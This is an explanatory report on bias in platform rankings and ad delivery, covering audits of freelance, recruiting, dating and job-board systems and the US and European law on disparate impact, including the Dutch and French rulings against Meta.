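Customer ratings are a further source of bias on freelance marketplaces. For *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces*, Hannák, Wagner and colleagues (2017) collected worker profiles from TaskRabbit and Fiverr in late 2015. TaskRabbit offered household help such as cleaning, and the sample included all 3,707 of its workers in 30 US cities. Fiverr offered online work such as logo design, and the sample included 9,788 of its workers from nine kinds of task. The researchers paid people to judge each worker's sex and race from the profile photo, as a customer would.

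On TaskRabbit, white women had about 10% fewer reviews than white men who had completed a similar number of tasks and had otherwise similar records. Black workers had slightly worse average ratings than white workers (0.97 versus 0.98). The gaps were larger on Fiverr, where Black workers had 38% fewer reviews than comparable white workers and an average rating of 3.0 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for white workers. But the Fiverr analysis didn't control for the number of jobs completed, so Black workers may have had fewer reviews because fewer customers hired them.

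The researchers then recorded the order in which TaskRabbit listed workers in its ten largest cities. White men ranked 6.5th out of 15 on average and Black men 7.4th, one of the researchers told the news site Mic for *Data shows race and sex bias is costly for gig economy workers*. After the researchers controlled for workers' records, white women also ranked lower than white men, but Black women ranked higher. Which groups ranked lower varied by city. On Fiverr, the researchers found no link between rank and anything they measured, including race and sex.

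Average rank is a rough guide to exposure. Someone who always ranks seventh has an exposure weight of 0.33. Someone who ranks first half the time and thirteenth the other half has the same average rank, but an average weight of 0.63. The TaskRabbit figures therefore show that Black men ranked lower, but not how much attention they lost.

Hannák and colleagues could not tell why TaskRabbit's rankings differed. They thought the most likely explanation was that the software learned from customers' behaviour, including ratings, reviews and clicks on profiles. But their analysis already controlled for average ratings and the number of reviews, so the remaining gap probably came from something else, such as clicks, which they couldn't see. The study found biased feedback and unequal rankings on the same site, but did not establish that one caused the other. Both sites may have changed in the more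 than ten years since then.

### CV searches and the problem of attribution

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines*, studied the CV search tools that recruiters used on Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder. They searched for 35 job titles in 20 US cities and collected data on 855,000 candidates. They tested whether the sites treated similar individuals unequally and whether results differed between men and women as groups. In separate experiments, they found that the sites did not use a candidate's inferred gender as an explicit input.

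That finding rules out the simplest form of discrimination but not an indirect one. According to the supplementary materials, the researchers also recorded how well each candidate's current job title and self-reported skills matched the search. If men and women describe the same work differently, a site that gives weight to matching words can rank them differently without using their sex. The study is also too old to show how these sites rank candidates now.

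Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), offers a newer way to separate these effects from outside the platform. The method takes candidates' rankings and their group membership, and removes from each whatever the candidates' visible, job-related features can explain. If the remainders are still associated, people with the same job-related features are ranking differently by group. The result depends on which features the auditor accepts as job-related. If these include customer ratings, the method will miss any prejudice already in the ratings.

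### Likes on a dating app

*Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) describes Breeze, a Dutch dating app with about 30,000 monthly users that suspected its own matching software of discriminating. Each day, the software chose a handful of profiles to show each user by predicting which pairs would like each other. It made these predictions from profile texts and users' earlier likes, and had no access to photos or data on ethnicity.

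Some users of the dating app Breeze said in a survey that they saw too little ethnic diversity. Breeze then examined the app and concluded that it was probably showing dark-skinned users less often than light-skinned ones. Breeze attributed this to a combination of three factors: most of its users were light-skinned, people often prefer dates of their own ethnicity, and the software favoured profiles with a higher predicted chance of a match.

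A dating app can come to show dark-skinned users less often even if both groups prefer their own group equally strongly. Suppose 90% of users are light-skinned, and everyone likes 20% of the profiles from their own group and 15% of those from the other. If the app picks profiles at random, light-skinned users receive likes 19.5% of the time and dark-skinned users 15.5%. A match needs a like from both people, so the gap in matches is proportionally wider, at about 3.8% compared with 2.4%. Software that learns from these results and promotes the most likely matches will then show dark-skinned users less often.

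On many other dating apps, users can keep rejecting suggestions until they find someone they like. Breeze limited how many profiles it showed each user per day, so a profile it ranked low might not appear at all.

Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, whether it was allowed to correct this. The Institute ruled in September 2023 that users could choose their dates as they wished, but that anti-discrimination law applied to the company's matching service. It found no direct discrimination, because the software didn't use ethnicity, but it did find indirect discrimination. Breeze had offered no justification, so the Institute said the company had to correct the effect.

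Breeze had also asked how far it could go to raise dark-skinned users' chances of a match. The Institute replied that measures to remove the disadvantage would not count as positive discrimination, because they would give dark-skinned users a more equal position rather than a privileged one.

The Institute's rulings are advisory, and this one rests on little evidence because the Institute accepted Breeze's account without measuring how often the app showed each group. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider the account plausible, citing research from the United States and Europe on ethnic preferences in online dating, but the size of the effect on Breeze is unknown.

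### LinkedIn's re-ranking

LinkedIn introduced a correction for candidate searches in 2018. Geyik and colleagues, who worked there, describe software that changes the order after the usual model has scored everyone. It takes the proportions of men and women among all the candidates who match the search, then tries to maintain them from the top of the list down:

> proportion × k, rounded down ≤ number from the group in the top k ≤ proportion × k, rounded up

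The software fills one place at a time. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the software picks that group's best remaining candidate. Otherwise, it picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate from the groups that haven't reached their maximum.

In the ten-person example, a man ranks first because he has the highest score. The top two must include one woman, so the highest-scoring woman comes second. Repeating these steps makes men and women alternate down the list, and women get 20% less exposure than men instead of 46% less. The list is fully representative under LinkedIn's rule, which is based on how many women are in each top section and not on who comes first within it.

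LinkedIn tested the change for three weeks with hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom received the new order. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. LinkedIn also compared each sex's share of the top 100 with its share of all matching candidates. On average, the worse-off sex in a search went from 77% of its expected share to 99%. (Geyik and colleagues report these figures as logarithms, −0.259 and −0.011.)

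The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted did not change significantly. LinkedIn therefore found no harm to its business and extended the new ranking to recruiters worldwide. But those totals combine men and women, so they don't show whether women received more messages.

*Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes* (2021) tested how people choose from a ranked list of candidates. The study recruited 1,079 people online, and each picked four candidates for jobs such as moving furniture or staffing an event. Fairer rankings improved outcomes for minority candidates, but the improvement depended on the job and the candidates' profiles, because participants also applied their own ideas of fairness.

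Re-ranking can't help people the first stage didn't retrieve. If half of the qualified people are women but only 30% of the retrieved profiles are women's, LinkedIn's method will aim for 30% women. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Jaenich and colleagues, who found that exposure depends more on who is retrieved than on where they are then ranked.

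MIT Technology Review (2021) reported that the recruitment site Monster also used behavioural data in its recommendations but did not correct the recommendations as LinkedIn did. Monster tried to attract users from diverse backgrounds and relied on employers to say whether the candidates it sent them were representative.

### An outside check on LinkedIn

Behzad and colleagues audited LinkedIn's candidate search between December 2024 and May 2025, using a cheaper version of the recruiter tool. They ran 78 searches that returned about 26,000 candidates and inferred sex from first names. Two of the researchers checked 5,700 profiles by hand and agreed with 95% of these labels.

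In nearly every search with a full candidate list, women made up a smaller share of the first 25 results than of the whole list. The gap had mostly disappeared by about the 75th result. In the 12 searches with the most complete data, the shortfall in the top 25, 50, 75 and 100 was significantly larger than the 1% that LinkedIn had reported. Women remained under-represented at the very top even after the researchers allowed for rounding, which makes exact proportions impossible in a short list.

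The researchers infer from the shrinking gap that LinkedIn probably still adjusts its rankings by sex, but this evidence is weaker than it appears. Six of the eight searches they ran to get nearly complete lists returned fewer than 200 candidates, so the top 100 included more than half of each of those lists. Women's share of the top 100 would approach their share of the whole list whether or not LinkedIn adjusted its rankings.

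The audit also measured how long candidates stayed near the top when the researchers repeated a search over five days. Among the first 25 and the first 50 results, the share of women who dropped out was about 7 percentage points higher than the share of men. A recruiter who returned to the search later in the week would therefore have been more likely to miss a woman than a man who had ranked high on the first day. Some of those who dropped out may have found jobs, but the researchers couldn't check this.

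These results may not apply to every recruiter. The cheaper tool showed full profiles only for people within three steps of the account holder's network, and the researchers chose the searches themselves. Their labels for race were too unreliable for firm conclusions.

### Jobs recommended to workers

Recruitment sites also rank jobs for job seekers. In *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Kuhn (2025) tested China's four largest job boards for gender bias. They created pairs of profiles that were identical except for the declared gender and a name to match it, then compared the jobs each board recommended.

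The differences were real but small, and 87.6% of the recommended ads were the same for both profiles. Jobs recommended to women paid 0.2% less on average and required 0.9% less experience. The ads for these jobs also used more stereotypically female wording, such as requests for patience, carefulness or an attractive appearance.

The gaps appeared before the profiles had viewed or applied for any job, and before recruiters could react to the profiles. The boards must therefore have used the declared gender or the name. Zhang and Kuhn think the declared gender is far more likely, since Chinese law allowed its use. Over the next six weeks, the profiles applied for the jobs at the top of their lists. The gap in stereotypically female wording grew, but the applications and recruiters' reactions added little to the other gaps.

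Six weeks of feedback may have less effect than years of feedback. The boards could also have trained their matching software on the behaviour of earlier users, and that influence would appear in the experiment's results from the start.

### Language models as rankers

Newer ranking software uses language models, which can match texts with similar meanings even when they share few words. A model can score each CV by how well it fits a job description, and the platform then sorts the CVs by score. Rezk and colleagues describe a test by Wilson and Caliskan, who changed only the names on identical CVs to suggest a different race or sex, then ranked them against a job description. If one group's names consistently rank higher, the difference can't be due to qualifications.

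Ranking CVs that are identical except for the name gives strong evidence of whether a name matters, but weaker evidence of how many opportunities people lose because of it. The CVs would otherwise tie, so a name that changes the score by 0.001 can decide the whole order. Among real applicants, whose scores vary widely, that difference would rarely change anyone's rank. A model could pass the test and still disadvantage women, for example by giving lower scores to CVs with career breaks.

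A recruiter who reviews the list may not notice a problem. In late 2025, Rezk and colleagues asked 21 people to examine Wikipedia search results from a keyword system and from MonoT5, a ranker built on a language model. Participants found MonoT5's results more convincing, and as they came to trust it, they became less critical and overlooked results that the researchers had manipulated. The study was small and did not involve CVs, but it suggests that human review may be a weaker safeguard when a ranker usually performs well.

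Testing a model on its own also leaves out the filters, behavioural data and re-ranking that a platform may add. Behzad and colleagues wanted to run controlled tests on LinkedIn with invented candidates, but its spam detection and identity checks made this difficult. They have asked LinkedIn to let researchers create test profiles that real recruiters would never see.

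## When is unintended discrimination unlawful, and who is responsible?

In the 1960s, the Duke Power Company in North Carolina required high school diplomas and aptitude tests for its better jobs. The requirements applied to everyone, but black residents were far less likely than white residents to have finished high school. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that an employer can't use a practice that excludes black workers unless it relates to job performance, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) traces the concept of disparate impact to this case and notes its influence on European law.

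No court appears to have decided, after a full trial, whether an ad delivery system causes unlawful disparate impact. Two European equality bodies have found that Facebook's delivery of job ads is indirect discrimination, but their decisions aren't binding. American courts have let similar claims go ahead without deciding whether they are true.

### The test, step by step

The US housing department (HUD) set out a clear version of the test for housing in 2013:

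1. The claimant identifies a practice, such as a landlord's rule for screening tenants.
2. The claimant proves that the practice has a disproportionate effect on a protected group, or predictably will have one.
3. The defendant must then prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest.
4. If the defendant succeeds, the claimant can still win by proving that another practice would serve the same interest with a less discriminatory effect.

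According to HUD (2026), the 2013 version drew partly on earlier court decisions and on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US law on employment discrimination. Under Title VII, the employer must justify the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity.

Under EU law, the claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The defendant must then prove that there was none. This shift in the burden of proof makes a large difference when only the defendant can see how a system works.

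### A system that maximises clicks

Suppose 100,000 men and 100,000 equally qualified women could see an ad for a warehouse job. The employer asks the platform to maximize clicks, and the platform shows the ad to 9,000 men and 3,000 women. Women see the ad at a third of the men's rate, far below the four-fifths benchmark.

The claimant would probably identify the practice as ranking users by predicted clicks. The platform could reply that the audience also depended on rival bids, the advertiser's budget and who was online. Title VII lets a claimant treat a whole decision process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis, and outsiders usually can't separate the parts of an ad auction.

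The platform's reply is stronger at the second step. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a housing case, the Supreme Court held that statistics alone are not enough and the claimant must show that the defendant's policy caused the disparity. A paired-ad audit helps to show causation because both ads face the same rivals. If the skew comes entirely from competition, the claimant would have to challenge the auction rule itself, which the platform also chose, although it did not choose other advertisers' bids.

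The platform would mainly defend its ad delivery as a way of showing people relevant ads, and could add that the employer chose the campaign objective. The claimant would answer that the employer's legitimate interest is filling the job, and that clicks are a poor measure of who could do it. In the 2021 audit of Facebook job ads, most of the differences also remained significant when the auditors chose reach instead of responses as the objective.

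Lack of intent is no defence to a disparate impact claim. Intent matters more in a disparate treatment claim, but a platform that feeds a user's sex into its predictions could face such a claim even if it did not intend to discriminate.

The fourth step may be the hardest for the platform. Suppose 2.0% of the men and 1.6% of the women who see the ad click on it. The original audience produces 180 clicks from men and 48 from women, 228 in total. An audience of 6,000 men and 6,000 women would produce 216, only 5% fewer. The platform could object that women cost more to reach, so the same budget would buy a smaller audience. A court would have to decide how much worse an alternative may perform, and there is no agreed figure.

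Meta would also have to explain why uncorrected delivery is necessary in Europe when it already corrects the delivery of job ads in the United States, using the system it built after its 2022 settlement. That would be difficult, though Meta could still argue that the correction costs too much, or that agreeing to a settlement doesn't prove that an alternative works.

### The employer or the platform?

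AlgorithmWatch points out that platforms optimise delivery without the advertiser's knowledge, yet advertisers who use them could be breaking the law. An employer can't see the platform's predictions, but it chooses the platform, the campaign objective and the ad's picture. Since disparate impact doesn't require intent, an employer can't rely on ignorance alone as a defence. A claimant would still have to show that something the employer did caused the unequal audience.

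The platform has more control, but employment law doesn't obviously cover platforms. Title VII applies to employers, employment agencies and trade unions, so a claimant has to show that the platform is one of these or rely on another law. In a complaint filed with the US employment regulator on behalf of Real Women in Trucking, Gupta Wessler alleges that Meta itself violated Title VII and the federal law against age discrimination.

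Laws on services and public accommodations (businesses open to everyone) avoid this difficulty, because the platform clearly provides a service to its users. Claimants relied on such laws in the Dutch case and in both American cases below. Holding rival advertisers responsible would be much harder, since they have no part in the employer's ad.

### The Dutch ruling

In 2023 Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights group, asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights to investigate Facebook's job ads. According to Prakken d'Oliveira's *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, they alleged discrimination by sex and age. They called the algorithm a "black box" because its workings are not public.

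The Institute ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta's Irish company, which runs Facebook in Europe, was indirectly discriminating by sex. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the two groups, the Institute treated offering job ads on Facebook as a service under Dutch equal treatment law. It accepted that Global Witness's tests created a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut.

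Global Witness had not controlled for qualifications, and it could not see why Facebook chose each viewer. A defendant in a US court would probably attack both weaknesses. In the Dutch case, Meta had the data that could have resolved them and had to use it to defend itself.

Meta acknowledged that gender could be one of the data points in its algorithm. The Institute concluded that Meta "has not refuted that this data point can promote stereotyping" (quoted in Dotto, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*).

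Meta's acknowledgement makes it less clear why the Institute called this indirect discrimination. In the Breeze case, it had ruled out direct discrimination because the dating app did not use ethnicity. Using a person's sex to predict which job ads to show them looks closer to direct discrimination, which European law allows only under narrow exceptions. But proving direct discrimination would probably have required evidence of how the system used sex, while proving indirect discrimination required only evidence of the system's effect.

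The Institute also held that Meta had a duty of care to investigate how far its algorithm stereotypes people and to counter that stereotyping. Meta had not shown that it had done so. Under this reasoning, a platform can't excuse an unequal result by saying that it never checked for one.

The claim about age failed. In an October 2026 interview with Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, said the tests had shown ads reaching some age groups more than others, but the Institute had not found age discrimination (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*). The interview does not include a reason, but one possibility is that Dutch law forbids age discrimination mainly in work and vocational training, whereas its ban on sex discrimination also covers services.

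Meta argued during the case that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it, and declined to comment to CNN after the ruling. In 2023 it had told CNN, correctly, that it did not let advertisers target job ads by gender, but the complaint was about how Meta delivered the ads.

The Institute's rulings are not legally binding, although a court would have to consider this one if the case went further. HRD therefore overstated the ruling when it reported that the Institute had "ordered" Meta to change its algorithm. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer, told CNN that the ruling could lead the data protection regulator to impose fines or require changes to the algorithm.

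### The French decision and what followed

France's equality body, the Defender of Rights, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. Global Witness had brought the case with two women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* reports that the Defender found Meta's system indirectly discriminated by treating Facebook users differently because of their gender. Meta rejected the decision.

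The Defender recommended that Meta's Irish company and Facebook France make the delivery of job ads non-discriminatory, and gave Meta three months to act. The Defender can publish a special report on a company that ignores its recommendations, and can submit observations to a court, but it can't impose a fine.

The three months ended in early 2026. There appears to be no public record that Meta changed its European delivery system in response, or that either case went to court. Bannor told Anadolu Ajansı that the Dutch ruling was the first to hold a large technology company to account under a European country's equal treatment law. That makes it an important precedent, but Bannor didn't describe any change to Facebook.

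### College ads in Washington, D.C.

The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in a Washington, D.C. court on 11 February 2025. It alleges that Meta steers ads for for-profit colleges towards black users and ads for public colleges towards white users, the pattern that the 2024 audit of college ads found. The court denied Meta's motion to dismiss the case on 24 July 2025, according to *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*, published by the Washington Lawyers' Committee, which represents the Center.

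A judge considering such a request assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would break the law, so the court made no finding that Meta discriminated. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, reports that the court called the claims "archetypal" discrimination. The court held that the alleged facts could amount to both disparate treatment and disparate impact under the D.C. Human Rights Act. Brody formerly led the legal team that developed the case, which was still pending when the article appeared in November 2025.

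The Center argues that useful ads are part of what people get for using Facebook and Instagram, so if the ads differ by race, black and white users receive services of different quality on the same terms.

It also relies on consumer protection law. Meta tells users that it shows them the ads most relevant to them as individuals. The court held that if Meta instead relies on stereotypes about groups, both its statements and its failure to disclose the practice could be deceptive. Brody argues that consumer protection claims would remain available even if courts narrowed disparate impact, because the legal test is different. But a deception claim might only lead Meta to describe its system more accurately, without changing who sees the ads.

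According to Brody, Meta argues that it shows people the most relevant ads and that any differences even out at scale. Brody answers with *Henderson v. United States* (1950), in which a railway had limited the dining seats for black passengers because few of them asked to dine. The Supreme Court held that average demand was "no answer to the particular passenger who is denied service". The comparison isn't exact, because the railway separated passengers openly by race, while Meta's system may never use race as an input. But the case supports the objection that a group's average interest is no reason to withhold an ad from a member who wants it.

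### *Liapes v. Facebook* and Section 230

Samantha Liapes, a Facebook user in California, alleged that Facebook did not show her certain insurance ads because of her age and sex. She sued under the Unruh Civil Rights Act, a state law that bars businesses from discriminating against customers. A trial court dismissed the claim, but an appeals court revived it in 2023.

The court decided only that Liapes could pursue her claim, but Techdirt's *An Appeals Court Broke Media Advertising* (2023) describes the decision as a finding of liability. The article's author works with the Copia Institute, which supported Facebook's request for the California Supreme Court to review the decision.

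The case is also of limited help against unintended skew. The Unruh Act generally requires intentional discrimination, and Liapes could meet that requirement because she alleged that Facebook used age and sex directly, both in its targeting tools and in delivery. A system that produced the same audience from thousands of weak proxies would be harder to challenge under this law.

Facebook's other defence was Section 230, a 1996 federal law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. The Copia Institute argues that if anything was wrong with an insurance ad, the advertiser was responsible, and that choosing whom to show it to is an editorial decision that Section 230 protects.

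The opposing argument is that the platform's own conduct can be the cause of the complaint. An ad for a warehouse job can be lawful, and the advertiser may have asked for it to reach everyone. If women still don't see it, that is the result of what the platform did. The appeals court in *Liapes* accepted a version of this argument. It followed an earlier federal decision against Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site that had required users to state their sex and then used the answers to match them. The federal court held that Section 230 did not protect the site because the site had contributed to the alleged illegality.

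Federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects platforms when their algorithms recommend content. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), one court held that it did, because Facebook was still acting as a publisher when its algorithms matched content to users. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another held that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's recommendations because they were TikTok's own speech. The Supreme Court did not decide the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023).

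The *Anderson* reasoning creates a problem for platforms that also rely on the First Amendment's free-speech protection. The Copia Institute compares Facebook to magazines, which choose content for particular readers, so that *Seventeen* carries different ads from a magazine for retired people. But if Facebook's choice of audience is its own expression, Facebook will find it harder to argue that the claim concerns only other people's content.

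### The federal retreat in the United States

President Trump's Executive Order 14281, signed on 23 April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the order, this liability creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination whenever groups have different outcomes. That claim is overstated for the 2013 housing test, which required the claimant to prove first that a particular practice caused the difference.

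That September, HUD told its staff to prioritize claims of intentional discrimination over disparate impact claims, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. HUD also withdrew eight guidance documents, effective 17 September 2025, but did not publish the notice until April 2026. They included its April 2024 guidance on digital advertising for housing and credit, according to Orrick's *HUD withdraws eight fair housing guidance documents as part of deregulatory review* (2026). That guidance explained how the Fair Housing Act could apply to ad delivery as well as targeting.

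On 14 January 2026, HUD proposed to rescind its disparate impact rule and leave the test to the courts. Comments closed on 13 February. HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026.

Other departments have already rescinded their disparate impact provisions. The Justice Department did so in December 2025, the Transportation Department in June 2026 (Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026)), the Education Department in July (ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026)) and the health department by October (KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026)).

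These rules mainly cover organisations that receive federal money, such as schools and hospitals. Since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, private claimants have been unable to sue these organisations for race discrimination under the disparate impact rules. Only the government could enforce them, so rescinding the rules removes most of the protection.

Housing and employment are different because neither the executive order nor a new HUD rule can repeal the statutes that allow disparate impact claims. The Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the Fair Housing Act itself allows these claims, and Congress wrote the test into Title VII in 1991. HUD says its proposal does not affect anyone's rights or obligations, and points out that since 2024 courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

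People have a legal right to sue, but it is hard to use. Someone who never saw a flat advertised has little reason to sue, and investigating an ad system takes data and money that few tenants have. HUD initiated the case that Meta settled in 2022. Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* warns that the proposal may narrow one of the few remaining ways to tackle structural barriers to affordable housing.

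States can fill part of the gap. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on 17 September 2026 stating that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in housing, lending, employment, education and health care. But state laws vary. The D.C. law allows disparate impact claims against businesses open to the public, while California's Unruh Act generally does not.

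### Sensitive data under the EU's Digital Services Act

Article 26 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from showing people ads based on profiling that uses special categories of personal data. These categories, defined in EU data protection law, include racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. Another article forbids platforms from showing any ads based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty are minors.

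Sex and age are not on the list of special categories, so the ban does not apply to a system that uses an adult's sex to decide whether to show them a job ad. The Dutch and French bodies considered this kind of problem.

Race is on the list, but proxies for it are harder to classify. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data can count as sensitive when they reveal a sensitive trait indirectly. A label such as Facebook's old "African American affinity" would probably fall under the ban. An interest in hiking is more common among some groups but reveals little about any one person's race, so it probably would not.

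The ban covers how a platform presents ads, so it applies to delivery as well as targeting. But it restricts only the data the platform uses, so the resulting audience can still be skewed. Facebook's Special Ad Audiences, for example, stayed heavily skewed even though the tool did not use sex or age. A European platform could likewise comply with Article 26 while showing a housing ad to very few members of an ethnic minority.

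The Act also gives users of the largest platforms a right to recommendations that don't rely on profiling. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Meta offered a chronological feed but did not display it prominently, and returned users to the profiled feed when they closed the app. In April 2025 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom and other organisations complained to the Irish regulator. Even a permanent chronological feed would only change the order of posts, and the ads between them could still come from an auction based on predicted clicks. Someone who isn't shown a job ad because of that auction has to rely on equality law, under which the unequal effect can be unlawful whatever data produced it.
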